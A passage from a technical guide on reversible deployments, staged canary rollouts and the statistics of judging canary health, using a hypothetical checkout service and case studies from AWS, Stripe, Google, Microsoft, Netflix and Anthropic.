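| A compensating action | A double charge | A charge and a refund, perhaps a bank fee |
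| Nothing | A wrong email, leaked addresses | All of it |

For changes in the top row, the design work is the compatibility described above.

Restoring data from a copy usually erases whatever customers did after the copy was made. Suppose the checkout takes ten orders a second. At 14:00 a bad version deletes old order records, the team notices at 14:30, and the last backup is from 02:00. If they restore it over the live database, they lose 12.5 hours of new orders, or 450,000. If the database also keeps a log of every write, they can restore the backup and replay the log up to 14:00, which reduces the loss to 18,000 orders. They can avoid losing any new orders by restoring into a separate database and copying only the missing records back. This is slower, and harder if the bad version altered records that customers have since changed again.

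Delayed deletion makes most restores unnecessary. The program marks an order as deleted and hides it, and a separate job erases it 30 days later. Until then, the team can bring it back by clearing the mark. Every version the team might roll back to must also hide marked orders, or the rollback will show customers orders they had deleted. Privacy rules may limit how long the team can keep deleted orders.

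A team can't be sure a backup works until it has restored it. A useful drill is to restore the latest backup into a separate database, run the checkout against it and record how long that took. The time matters because customers may be waiting. Zhang and colleagues note that full restoration took around two days after an upgrade caused severe data loss at Dropbox in 2014. Backups also need separate credentials, so that a faulty script or an AI agent that deletes the database can't delete the backups too.

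A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a double charge. If the system records the order number for each charge and the version that made it, the team can find the customers to repay with one query instead of searching all 15,000 requests from the earlier example. Each refund also needs its own identifier so that a retry doesn't pay the customer twice. The team should write and test the refund program before releasing a change to how it charges customers.

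A program can record how to reverse each change it makes to a company's own data. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends running critical tasks through a script that saves an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a tool for reversing AI agents' changes, told IT Brew that actions outside a company's control, such as bank transfers, are harder to undo.

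A team can delay or limit actions that it can't undo. Holding order confirmations for ten minutes gives the team time to delete them if the new version is faulty. Customers won't wait ten minutes for a login code, so it is more practical to cap how many codes the new version can send. Card payments already allow a delay, because a shop can authorise a payment first and collect the money later. Cancelling a mistaken authorisation is simpler than refunding a charge. Leaked data is the hardest case. The team can replace leaked passwords, but customers can't easily change their home addresses, so the best protection is to store less data.

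### Marking a change before it ships

Engineers need to know that a change can't go back before they deploy it, and software can help them notice. PlanetScale has a bot that recognises the type of each database change and comments with the safe order: for a new column, the database first and then the code; for a removal, the code first. GitLab staff have proposed an automatic check that rejects any security fix containing one of the migrations that block rollback (GitLab's *Loop in PSIRT*). Neither would notice a refund or an email, so somebody still has to go through questions like these:

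1. Can the previous version read everything the new one writes, including messages, files and cache entries?
2. Does the change remove or rename anything that the previous version uses, even through a library?
3. If the change depends on an earlier preparatory deployment, has someone confirmed that it reached every server?
4. Has the team rolled this change back in a test, after both versions had run together?
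5. Does the change charge, send or publish anything outside the company? If so, what is the compensating action, or how long is the delay?
6. If recovery depends on a backup, when did someone last restore one, how long did it take, and which writes would be lost?
7. What is the oldest version that can run once this change is live?

If the answer to question 7 is "only the new one", or if a rollback would leave damage that the team has no tested way to repair, the team should label the change "no rollback" in the deployment record. They should ship it separately from other changes, with a fresh backup and a written repair plan, while the people who can carry out that plan are at work.

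## Planning the stages of a rollout

The size of each stage limits how much harm a bad change does before the team reverses it. The checkout's original bug makes a further 20% of requests fail. If the team takes ten minutes to reverse it, 120,000 extra requests fail at full exposure, 6,000 at 5% and 1,200 at 1%. Ten minutes is realistic for a team with good automation. Slack reports that many of its automatic rollbacks kept customer impact under ten minutes.

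Small stages help only if somebody notices the fault. If the same defect goes unnoticed for an hour at 1%, 7,200 requests fail, more than would fail in ten minutes at 5%. The first group therefore has to be small, but busy and varied enough to reveal a fault.

### Who gets the change first

The simplest way to divide production is by machine. If the team installs the new version on one of the checkout's 20 servers, that server gets about 5% of requests, and a crash or memory leak affects only that server. To go below 5%, the team can split by request instead, using a router that sends a random 1% of requests to the new version. The payments company Stripe combines the two by starting each change on a single production machine that gets only a small share of traffic (Stripe, 2024).

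Neither method keeps a customer on one version. Suppose a visit to the checkout takes ten requests, and the new version fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If each request has a 5% chance of reaching the new version, 40% of customers will reach it at least once, and 9.6% will see an error. If the team assigns 5% of customers to the new version instead, the same number of requests fail but only 4.5% of customers see an error. Those customers are worse off, though, because their retries also go to the new version and have the same 20% chance of failing. With random routing, a retry will probably reach the old version and succeed.

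Mixing versions within a visit can also cause the compatibility faults described earlier. Google describes a less obvious case, in which the canary's response changes what the customer's device sends next, and that request goes to the control group and makes it malfunction.

Vercel's *Rolling Releases* explains one way to keep users on a single version. Each visitor's browser stores a number between 0 and 1, and the visitor gets the new version if that number is no greater than the share exposed at the current stage. When the share grows from 5% to 25%, visitors with numbers between 0.05 and 0.25 join those already on the new version, and nobody returns to the old one. If a visitor has the old page open when they are moved, a separate setting, Skew Protection, keeps sending that page's requests to the old backend until they reload it.

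Vercel warns that a percentage of users may not make the same percentage of requests. If one corporate buyer makes 10% of the checkout's requests and is assigned to the 5% group, that group makes about 14.5% of the requests.

A team can also start with the customers whom a failure would harm least. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, does this with Workers, its service for running customers' code. It runs several independent copies of the Workers runtime for different groups of customers, including one that handles only free customers, and updates that one first. The drawback is that free customers are always the first exposed to a bad update. They also may not use the functions that large paying customers depend on, in which case the first stage provides little evidence about those functions.

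Splitting by region can contain the widest range of faults. AWS divides its infrastructure into Regions, each with several Availability Zones, which are groups of data centres built to fail independently. AWS says one of the most important rules for its own deployments is to avoid changing more than one zone in a Region at the same time. If each region has its own database, a version that overloads or corrupts the database harms only that region. But regions differ in payment methods and busy hours, so it is harder to tell whether a difference in errors comes from the new version.

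| Split by | What it contains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Crashes and memory leaks on one server | Customers meet both versions; shared databases suffer |
| Request | An exact share of traffic, however small | Customers meet both versions; shared databases suffer |
| User | Errors and confusing changes, to a fixed group of people | Heavy users distort the share; shared databases suffer |
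| Customer class | Harm to the most important customers | The first group may not use what changed |
| Region | Most faults, if the region has its own database | The region may not resemble the others |

Teams can combine these methods. AWS starts with one machine in one region, and the checkout team could assign 1% of customers to a single server.

### How large a stage, and how long

Google recommends a small first stage because the team knows nothing yet about how the release behaves, and larger ones later to pick up subtler problems. The bake time then depends on how often customers use whatever might be broken:

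*minimum wait = examples needed ÷ (how often they occur × share exposed)*

The checkout takes ten orders a second. Suppose one in 100 uses a gift card and the team wants to see 100 gift-card orders on the new version. That takes about 28 hours at 1% exposure, about five and a half hours at 5%, and just over an hour at 25%. The team should use the 1% stage to look for faults that affect most orders, and leave gift cards until the 25% stage rather than hold the rollout at 1% for a day to test them.

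A fixed waiting time is risky because traffic varies. The hour after 4 a.m. may bring almost no orders. AWS (2021) therefore also requires a minimum amount of data, such as 100 requests of a particular type, before a rollout advances.

Some jobs take too long to test by waiting for a set number of requests. For programs that process long jobs, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes. If the checkout settles its accounts with the bank each night and a rollout is completed in one afternoon, the new settlement code will first run after it has reached every server.

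### Defects that appear after six hours, or only at full load

Suppose the new version slowly leaks memory, and a server running it starts to fail 20% of its requests after six hours. The team installs it on one server at 9:00, four more at 11:00 and the last 15 at 13:00. No stage lasts six hours, so the rollout finishes with no sign of trouble. At 15:00 the first server starts to fail requests. The next four will follow at 17:00 and the rest at 19:00, so the team has two hours to act while only 5% of traffic is affected. If they take ten minutes, 6,000 requests fail. If the team had installed the new version on all 20 servers at 9:00, they would all have started to fail requests at 15:00, and 120,000 requests would have failed in the same ten minutes.

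This works only if someone is still watching after the rollout has reached everyone, and if the gaps between stages are longer than the time the team needs to react. The defect's timing must also depend on how long each server has been running. A certificate that expires at 15:00, for example, fails on every server at once. Frequent deployments can hide defects that take time to appear, because each deployment restarts the servers. A team that deploys every hour might not see the leak until the first weekend without deployments.

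Staggering gives no such warning of a defect that appears only under full load. Suppose the checkout receives 1,000 requests a second and its database can handle 1,800 queries a second. The old version makes one query per request and the new version makes two. The total is 1,050 queries a second at 5% exposure, 1,250 at 25% and 1,500 at 50%, all within the limit. At 100% it is 2,000, and the database fails for every customer at once, even though all the earlier stages passed.

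Brooker (2022) writes in a blog post on deployment that new components in an old system can change how the entire system behaves. A team can predict some of the resulting failures. In this example, the canary makes twice as many queries per request from the first minute, so the team can multiply by full traffic to see that the database won't cope. Other failures are harder to predict, such as the conflicts between database writes that Google mentions, which can grow much faster than traffic. The best protection is to take one small region with its own database to 100% before starting on the others. A team with only one region should take the last step shortly before a busy period, with engineers at their desks.

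### Schedules that companies use

| Company | First stage | Later stages | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | One machine or container, usually at most 10% of a Region's or zone's requests | One quiet Region, one busy Region, then groups of three, up to 12, and the rest | At least 1 hour after each one-machine stage, 12 hours after the first Region and 2–4 hours after each later group |
| Stripe | One machine | 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% and upwards | Pauses of unspecified length |
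| Vercel (an example for customers) | 10% | 50%, then 100% | 5 minutes, then 10 minutes |
| Cloudflare (Workers) | Free customers | Other groups, with the most critical updated more slowly | Not published |

The AWS schedule comes from a 2020 article by AWS engineer Clare Liguori, when the company had 24 Regions. Updating them one by one could have taken weeks, so AWS groups them into waves. The quiet Region goes first to limit the damage if the change is bad, and the busy one goes second because customers there are likely to use all the new code. Within a Region, at most a third of the machines change at once. The listed waits add up to little more than a day, but AWS adds more waits between zones and doesn't start deployments at night or at weekends, so a typical change takes four or five business days to reach every Region. AWS's later guidance, *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*,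 still recommends waves of increasing size.

Vercel's customers set the percentage and duration of each stage, and can have the rollout advance automatically or approve each stage themselves. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) describes Vercel as moving through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% at six hours a stage, but Vercel's documentation doesn't prescribe that schedule. The five-minute wait in the example would be long enough to catch only severe faults in the checkout, because at 10% exposure five minutes brings 30,000 requests but only about three gift-card orders.

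A slow rollout can still be reversed quickly, as paddo points out. According to Vercel's *Rolling Releases are now generally available*, updates to a rollout reach Vercel's whole network in under 300 milliseconds, whether the previous stage lasted five minutes or six hours.

Teams that check each stage should expect to roll back often. Stripe (2023), the company's annual letter for 2022, reports that it deployed its core payments APIs (the interfaces that businesses' software uses to take payments) 5,978 times that year. Of those deployments, 1,100 (18%, or about three a day) failed the company's acceptance criteria and were rolled back automatically. Stripe put the reliability of its API above 99.999% in the same year. The letter doesn't give the number of false alarms, so we can't conclude that all 1,100 deployments would have harmed customers.

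Stripe has also described a bad change that reached 1% of its most critical traffic on 8 February 2024 and caused a six-minute incident. The three businesses it affected most had 39, 15 and 12 failed payments. Stripe called it the biggest incident of the year so far.

### One rollout at a time, or several

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements, and engineers have to keep track of more combinations of versions, which is hardest during an outage. Vercel enforces this rule for each project. If someone tries to promote another version during a rolling release, nothing changes until the team completes or aborts that release.

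Cloudflare, by contrast, overlaps its Workers releases. In one seven-day period in 2026, it started more than 50 deployments, or about one every three hours, and their waves often ran in parallel with those of the releases before and after. AWS also lets new changes into the first stage as soon as the previous set has moved to the second. Companies that change their software this often have little choice but to overlap releases. Stripe merged well over a thousand production pull requests a day on average, according to its *Opening remarks and product keynote* (2026).

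The two approaches are compatible if each part of production tests only one new version at a time. For example, version 71 can bake in one region while version 72 bakes in another. However, version 72 normally contains version 71's changes, so the team has to withdraw both if version 71 is bad. Regions that share a database can also interfere with each other.

If a serious alarm goes off for any of a team's services, AWS rolls back all of that team's deployments in progress in the Region, without first working out which one is at fault. This also rolls back some good changes, but the team can deploy them again later. The checkout has 20 servers and one database, so its team should follow Google's advice, at least until many agents are deploying at once and a single queue becomes too slow.

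### What waiting costs

Long rollouts make releases bigger. Suppose the checkout team merges ten changes a day and one in 100 is bad. If the team releases every day, 9.6% of releases contain at least one bad change. If each rollout takes five working days and only one runs at a time, each release contains 50 changes and 39% of releases contain at least one bad change. Rolling back a release because of one bad change also removes the other 49, and the team has to search all 50 for the cause.

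Intercom's *The safety of speed* (2026) argues for moving fast because unreleased code accumulates risk and small batches reduce it. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, gets merged code to customers in an average of 12 minutes and ships about 180 times each workday. The argument for small batches is persuasive, but a team can ship small batches and still expose each one in stages. Intercom also aims for availability of at least 99.8%, which would allow about 17 hours of downtime a year. A payments company aiming for 99.999% would be allowed only about five minutes, so it has more reason to wait.

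Security fixes are the most difficult case, because customers are at risk until they get the new version. A determined attacker can keep exploiting the flaw until the rollout reaches 100%. If 95% of requests go to repaired servers at random, the attacker needs only 20 attempts on average to reach an unrepaired one. During a Vercel rolling release, anyone can request the old version by adding a parameter to the URL.

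But an urgent fix can also be faulty, and developers have less time to test it. For these fixes, AWS keeps every stage but shortens the waits. The organisation's most senior engineers have to review the change, its urgency and its risks. The team keeps the fix as small as possible, limits what else is in the pipeline and watches the deployment, which normally runs unattended. This seems the right compromise, since even a very short first stage can reveal a severe fault. In ten minutes at 1%, the checkout's new version gets 6,000 requests. About six would normally fail, but about 1,200 would fail with the defect that affects 20% of requests.

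### A sample plan for the checkout

The plan below is for an ordinary change to the checkout, with the rollout split by user. The rollout starts on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday morning, and only if no serious alarm is active.

| Stage | Minimum wait | Minimum traffic | Roll back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, with test cards | 30 minutes | 50 orders, including refunds | Any order fails or has the wrong total |
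| 1% of customers, from 10:00 | 1 hour | 300 orders | More than 1% of requests fail, or a server crashes |
| 5%, from 11:00 | 2 hours | 3,000 orders | The canary fails twice as often as the control group, or makes 10% more database queries per request |
| 25%, from 13:00 | Until 10:00 the next day | 100 orders with each payment method, and one nightly settlement | Either of the 5% limits is passed, or memory use keeps rising |
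| 50%, from 10:00 | 3 hours, including the midday peak | 50,000 orders | Any earlier limit is passed, or the database would be over 80% full at 100% exposure |
| 100%, from 13:00 | 24 hours with the old servers on standby | One full day's orders | Any earlier limit is passed |

The rollout advances only when it has met both minimums. A double charge at any stage stops it immediately, whatever the error rate. The exact limits need to allow for random variation, since at 1% exposure a few bad requests can look like a trend. With this timetable, the six-hour memory leak would appear on the first server at 16:00, three hours before it reached the others.

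Anyone on the team may stop the rollout or roll it back without asking permission. A rollback can move faster than the rollout. For example, some AWS teams install a new version on 5% of their machines at a time but restore the old one on 33% at a time.

The engineer on call may shorten the waits for a change that ends an outage, once a colleague has reviewed the change. To shorten them for a security fix, the head of the service and an experienced engineer who didn't write the fix must both agree. The fix spends ten minutes at 1% and ten at 25% before going to everyone, while both of them watch and no other change is in progress. Nobody may skip the 1% stage, and the author of a change, whether a person or an AI agent, may not approve its faster schedule. A change marked "no rollback" takes the full time unless delay is clearly more dangerous.

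The deployment tool should enforce these rules, because a script can skip stages by accident. On Vercel, running the ordinary promote command on a version already in a rolling release completes the rollout to 100%. A script that runs the command, gets no reply and tries again could move a version from 5% of customers to all of them.

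## Judging whether the canary is healthy

At each stage of the checkout's plan, software can decide whether to promote the new version, keep waiting or roll back. If version 81 had the original bug, which makes a further 20% of requests fail, the decision at the 1% stage would be easy, but smaller differences are harder to judge. If the canary has failed 14 requests and an equally busy control group has failed nine, that is only weak evidence that version 81 is worse, because two groups running the same version would split 23 failures at least that unevenly about 40% of the time.

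### Choosing what to measure

Google recommends ranking a service's metrics by how well they reflect problems users would notice, and comparing only the top few, perhaps a dozen at most. Failed requests and slow responses usually rank highest. Processor use ranks low because it can rise without affecting users, and engineers start to ignore a canary check that often raises false alarms.

Google has a shared service for these comparisons, the Canary Analysis Service (CAS), which evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day in 2018. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that good metrics were surprisingly rare. A good metric is stable while the service is healthy and changes sharply when it isn't. Much of what Google's systems record is useful only for debugging narrow problems, and comparing all of it usually gave poor results.

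The checkout team could compare the share of requests that fail, the share that take longer than two seconds, server crashes, and completed orders per visit. Tracking completed orders helps the team catch faults that produce no errors. If version 81 hides the "Pay" button on some phones, those customers can't send a payment request, so no request fails, but completed orders per visit fall. The team should choose the metrics and limits before the rollout starts, so that the author of a change, whether a person or an AI agent, can't pick ones that the change passes.

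Each metric should cover no more time than the canary has been running. Google gives the example of a 30-minute canary judged on errors per hour. If an unrelated problem caused errors just before the rollout, the hourly count still includes them, so the new version may get the blame.

### A fair control group

The 20 servers already running the old version make a poor control group because their caches have filled over days of running, while the canary starts with an empty cache and may be slow at first whatever code it runs. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley draw on experience at Google and the navigation app Waze to recommend starting an equal number of fresh servers with the old version at the same time as the canary, and sending them the same type and amount of traffic. At the 1% stage, the checkout team would start two new servers, one with each version, and send 1% of customers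 to each.

The team can check this setup by running the old version in both groups. Davidovich and Chamley say the analysis should then always pass, although a test with a 1% false-alarm rate will still fail about one time in 100. They also recommend trying a version with a deliberate fault, which the analysis should reject.

Comparing production before and after a change, without a control group, can mislead a team because time is one of the biggest causes of change in a service's metrics, according to Google. Some teams still compare this way, and a blue-green switch encourages it by moving all the traffic at once. Suppose the checkout switches versions at 9:00, and at 9:10 a bank that processes some of its payments develops a fault. Failures rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the team rolls back the new version even though it didn't cause the increase.

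The comparison can also hide a bad version. If the bank's fault started before the switch and ended just after it, the failure rate might fall from 0.4% to 0.3% even though version 81 had tripled the normal rate. With a control group running at the same time, the bank's fault would affect both groups about equally. A team with two environments can get the same benefit by splitting traffic between them for a while before moving all of it.

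### Telling a fault from chance

For failure counts, a common method is Fisher's exact test. The team assumes that the version makes no difference and calculates how often chance alone would put so many of the failures in the canary. If the canary handled *a* requests, the control group handled *b*, and *m* requests failed in total, the probability that exactly *k* of those failures were in the canary is:

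*C(a, k) × C(b, m − k) ÷ C(a + b, m)*

Here *C(a, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *a*. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities for the observed *k* and every larger value.

If the canary is as reliable as the old version, both handle the same number of requests, and failures are rare, then which group each failure falls in is almost like a coin toss. Suppose each group handles 5,000 requests and ten fail in total. Chance would put at least nine of the ten failures in the canary about 1.1% of the time, and all ten about 0.1% of the time. A team that rolls back when the p-value is below 1% would therefore roll back for ten out of ten but not for nine.

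Response times need a different test because a few very long ones can distort an average. The Mann-Whitney U test uses only their order. Software compares every canary request with every control request and counts the pairs in which the canary request was slower. Suppose three canary requests take 210, 250 and 900 milliseconds and three control requests take 180, 200 and 220. The canary request is slower in eight of the nine pairs. If the new version made no difference, a count of eight or more would still occur 10% of the time, so three requests per group are too few to show that the canary is slower. The 900-millisecond request has the same effect on the count as a 300-millisecond one would, so a single extreme value can't set off an alarm.

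Dauginis and Chen report that CloudKitchens chose the Mann-Whitney test because it gave the fewest false alarms of the methods they tried on the company's data. They later added Fisher's test for failure rates, and it performed much better when there was little data.

Mann-Whitney can miss a fault that affects only a few requests. If 1% of the canary's requests hang and the rest are unaffected, the canary is slower in 50.5% of pairs instead of 50%. The checkout team can cover this case by counting every request longer than two seconds as a failure and applying Fisher's test.

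### Looking more than once

Both tests are designed for a single look at the data, at a time chosen in advance. But engineers check early and repeatedly so that they don't take an hour to discover that every payment is failing, and each look gives random variation another chance to trigger a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced looks at a 5% test raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. This is lower than the 40% expected if each look used only new data, because later looks include the earlier results.

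*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix developers did this with the company's own canary tool. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated 100 canaries in which the two groups were identical. They tested at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Mann-Whitney raised a false alarm in 57 of the runs, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another standard method, did so in 64.

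Their alternative, a sequential test, raised none. A sequential test stays valid however often anybody looks. For each group, the software plots the share of requests that finished within any given time and draws an error band around the curve. An ordinary band is wide enough to contain the true curve at one chosen moment, with a probability of, say, 99%. The sequential band is wide enough to contain it at every moment from the first observation onwards. After *n* observations it extends this far on either side of the curve, a result that Lindon and colleagues took from the statisticians Howard and Ramdas:

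*0.85 × √[(ln ln(e × n) + 0.8 × ln(1612 ÷ α)) ÷ n]*

Here *α* is the probability of error that the team accepts. With 1,000 observations and an *α* of 1%, the distance is 9.2 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for an ordinary band. The sequential band is wider because it allows the team to look at the data at any time, and the team needs about three times as much data to make it as narrow as the ordinary one.

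The team also uses the bands to decide whether to roll back, promote the new version or wait. It rolls back as soon as the two bands separate at any response time and the canary is the slower one. It promotes the new version once the data rule out a difference larger than a tolerance it chose beforehand, and waits if neither condition is met. With a tolerance of five percentage points and an *α* of 1%, the formula gives a maximum of about 58,000 requests per group, which takes just over an hour and a half at 1% of the checkout's traffic.

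The tolerance matters because a canary can look healthy simply because it has had little traffic. A version that fails 0.5% of requests has a 61% chance of serving its first 100 requests without a failure.

Lindon and colleagues describe two real canaries of Netflix's viewing software. In one, the new version made films and programmes slower to start, and the test detected it after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected a drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes. These two selected cases don't show the typical detection time across all canaries. Netflix also has a huge audience, and the researchers acknowledge that detection takes longer on rarely used devices.

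A five-point tolerance is far too coarse for a failure rate that should stay near 0.1%. For failures, the checkout team could use a sequential test from Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, which uses only the group that each new failure came from. If the groups get equal traffic and the versions are equally good, the next failure is as likely to come from one as from the other. This holds at any time of day, since busy periods affect both groups. In the simplest form of the test, after *a* failures in the canary and *b* in the control group, the software calculates:

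*odds = 2^(a + b) × a! × b! ÷ (a + b + 1)!*

The software stops the rollout when the odds reach 1 ÷ *α*, or 100 for a 1% test. With 14 failures in the canary and nine in the baseline, the odds are 0.43, so the checkout team waits. If version 81 fails 0.5% of requests, a typical count after eight minutes is 25 failures against five. That raises the odds to 243, and the software rolls the version back. With the original bug, almost every failure would come from the canary. The odds would pass 100 at the eleventh canary failure in a row, after about six seconds.

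### How much traffic a decision needs

The team can calculate in advance how many requests each group needs. For a single comparison of failure rates, where *p₁* is the normal rate and *p₂* is the rate the team wants to detect, the number per group is approximately:

*n = 13.02 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

The number 13.02 comes from using a one-sided test, which checks only whether the canary is worse. The test flags 1% of good versions and has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of catching a version that fails at the higher rate.

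| Failure rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests per group | Time at 1% of traffic | At 5% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1% (the original bug) | About 50 | 5 seconds | 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 0.5% | 4,900 | 8 minutes | Under 2 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 0.2% | 39,000 | 65 minutes | 13 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 0.12% | 715,000 | 20 hours | 4 hours | 48 minutes |

The shortest times are theoretical, because monitoring systems take time to collect data and CAS needs at least five minutes of it. The long times do constrain the team. If version 81 passes an hour at 1%, its failure rate probably hasn't doubled, but the team can't rule out a smaller rise. A rise to 0.12% would cause about 17,000 extra failures a day at full traffic, and the team is unlikely to detect it before the 25% stage of the checkout's plan.

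Part of the delay comes from random variation in the small control group. Comparing the canary with all the remaining traffic would roughly halve the number of requests the canary needs, but the older servers would bring back the differences that the fresh control group was meant to remove. The team could reasonably use the fresh group for the first hour, then switch to all the remaining traffic once the canary's cache is full.

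### Why half the alarms can be false

Even a good canary analysis can raise mostly false alarms when bad releases are rare. Suppose 5% of the checkout's releases are bad, and the analysis catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 2,000 releases, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 95 of the 1,900 good ones, so just over half of its 185 alarms are false. If the team gets it to flag only 1% of good releases while still catching 90% of the bad ones, only 19 of 109 alarms are false.

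Adding metrics makes false alarms more common. If a release has to pass 12 independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, 11% of good releases will fail at least one. Lowering each check's rate to 0.1% would reduce the share of good releases that fail to 1.2%, but each check would then need nearly 50% more traffic to detect the same problems as reliably.

People who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. Davidovič and Beyer describe incidents in which users ignored a failure reported by CAS and released a broken version. CAS also learned what was normal for each program from earlier results, so if someone kept retrying a release with a dangerous fault, it eventually treated the fault as normal and stopped flagging it.

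At first, CloudKitchens rolled back a release if any check failed, and unreliable metrics caused many unnecessary rollbacks. It now sorts its checks into three levels. A failed "critical" check rolls the release back immediately, a failed "warn" check pages the responsible engineer, who decides whether to roll back, and a "debug" check only records the result. Engineers promote a check to a higher level once it has performed well. To measure the checks' performance, staff label a random sample of releases by hand and an AI model classifies the rest.

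In the third quarter of 2025, CloudKitchens' canaries blocked more than 1,100 releases, 82% more than in the previous quarter. The number of canary releases grew by only 28%, so the number blocked per canary release rose by about 42%. Dauginis and Chen attribute the increase to their improvements to the system. Developers might also have submitted more bad releases, though Dauginis and Chen say they have not seen code quality fall. They do not publish the false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how many of the blocked releases would have harmed customers.

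*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Microsoft used to monitor rollouts across its Azure cloud. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, often several on the same group of machines, so it was hard to tell which one had caused a fault. When faults rose far above a forecast based on the previous 30 days, Gandalf looked for a rollout that could have caused them. Each fault counted as a vote for blaming updates installed on that machine before the fault and against blaming those installed after it, with more weight for recent updates. Gandalf then checked whether the faults were concentrated on machines that had received the suspected update.

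Gandalf's fast analysis produced a decision in about five minutes, using data from the hour before and after each deployment. A slower analysis took about three hours and covered 30 days of data. It was meant to catch delayed faults, such as one that appeared more than 32 hours after an update.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' software. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 92.4%. Its reported recall, the share of bad rollouts caught, was 100%, but this means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf may have missed smaller faults.

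For the services that manage Azure, 37 of Gandalf's 39 alarms were correct, a precision of 94.9%. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, but they also report that Gandalf missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 faults, which is a recall of about 95% by the usual definition. The 99.8% figure appears to be the share of approved deployments that were sound. Only about 3% of these deployments were bad, yet few alarms were false because Gandalf flagged fewer than 0.2% of the good ones.

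The number of outages such a system prevents is harder to measure, because nobody knows how bad a blocked release would have been. The CAS team ended up studying large outages that CAS could have caught but didn't. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and say that groups that don't use it have noticeably more such outages. Those groups may also differ in other ways, such as running systems that are harder to test.

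### Faults that the comparison misses

Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. Some of the other incidents probably have nothing to do with releases, but a canary can also miss faults in the new version.

Suppose version 81 accidentally removes the address, or endpoint, that handles gift-card refunds. The control group has response times and failure counts for that endpoint, but the canary has none, so the software can't compare them. The canary answers refund requests with a "not found" code, but Google suggests leaving such codes out of canary analysis because customers also trigger them by following broken links. It recommends a separate program that regularly requests important endpoints and checks that they still work. CloudKitchens instead tracks whole transactions through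 its most important services and compares how many succeed and how long they take.

A bad change can even make the canary look healthier than the control group. CloudKitchens has had outages in which someone changed a data format to one that only the new version could read. The old servers failed on the new data, so the canary had the lower error rate. A rule that rejects a canary only when it does worse than the control group would have promoted that version.

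Faults in shared systems can affect the canary and the control group at once. If version 81 overloads the database, both groups slow down and the difference between them stays small. The absolute limit of 1% failed requests in the checkout's plan should therefore apply to the control group as well.

A new version can also harm another team's service. During one Azure update, failures appeared in a component that wasn't being updated. Gandalf stopped the rollout, but the team making the update believed from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found a fault in its own code. To help detect this kind of harm, CAS lets teams compare the servers that receive the canary's requests with those that receive the control group's.

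A bug that affects only rare requests barely changes the overall failure rate. If version 81 breaks every gift-card order and each one causes a single failed request, the overall rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%. With the canary at 1% of traffic, the team would need about three days to detect that. If the team counts gift-card orders separately, it can detect the problem in less than an hour and a half, because five failures out of five in the canary and none out of five in the control group are enough. But every extra category is another check that can raise a false alarm, so the team should separate only the ones that matter most.

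### Slow losses of quality

Some faults make results worse even though every request succeeds. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had deteriorated. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

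| Change | Dates | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again at every turn, making the tool forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

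The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation at first. The bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

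Anthropic spent several weeks testing the instruction to write less, and its evaluations (sets of tasks with scored answers) showed no decline. When it ran a broader set of evaluations after the complaints, one showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is hard to detect, since by the sample-size formula, detecting a fall in a model's success rate from 60% to 57% takes about 7,000 attempts with each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

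A canary might still have caught the second change through another metric, usage per session, which is easy to compare between two groups. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the tool could no longer reuse stored work from earlier in a session. For the comparison to work, the team would have to keep each user on one version and look at resumed sessions separately.

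Anthropic has promised longer trial periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. Gradual rollouts are unlikely to be enough without better measurements. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes earlier bugs that degraded Claude's answers even though the company normally deployed to small canary groups first. One bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. After 24 days, a routine change to how traffic was distributed increased the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

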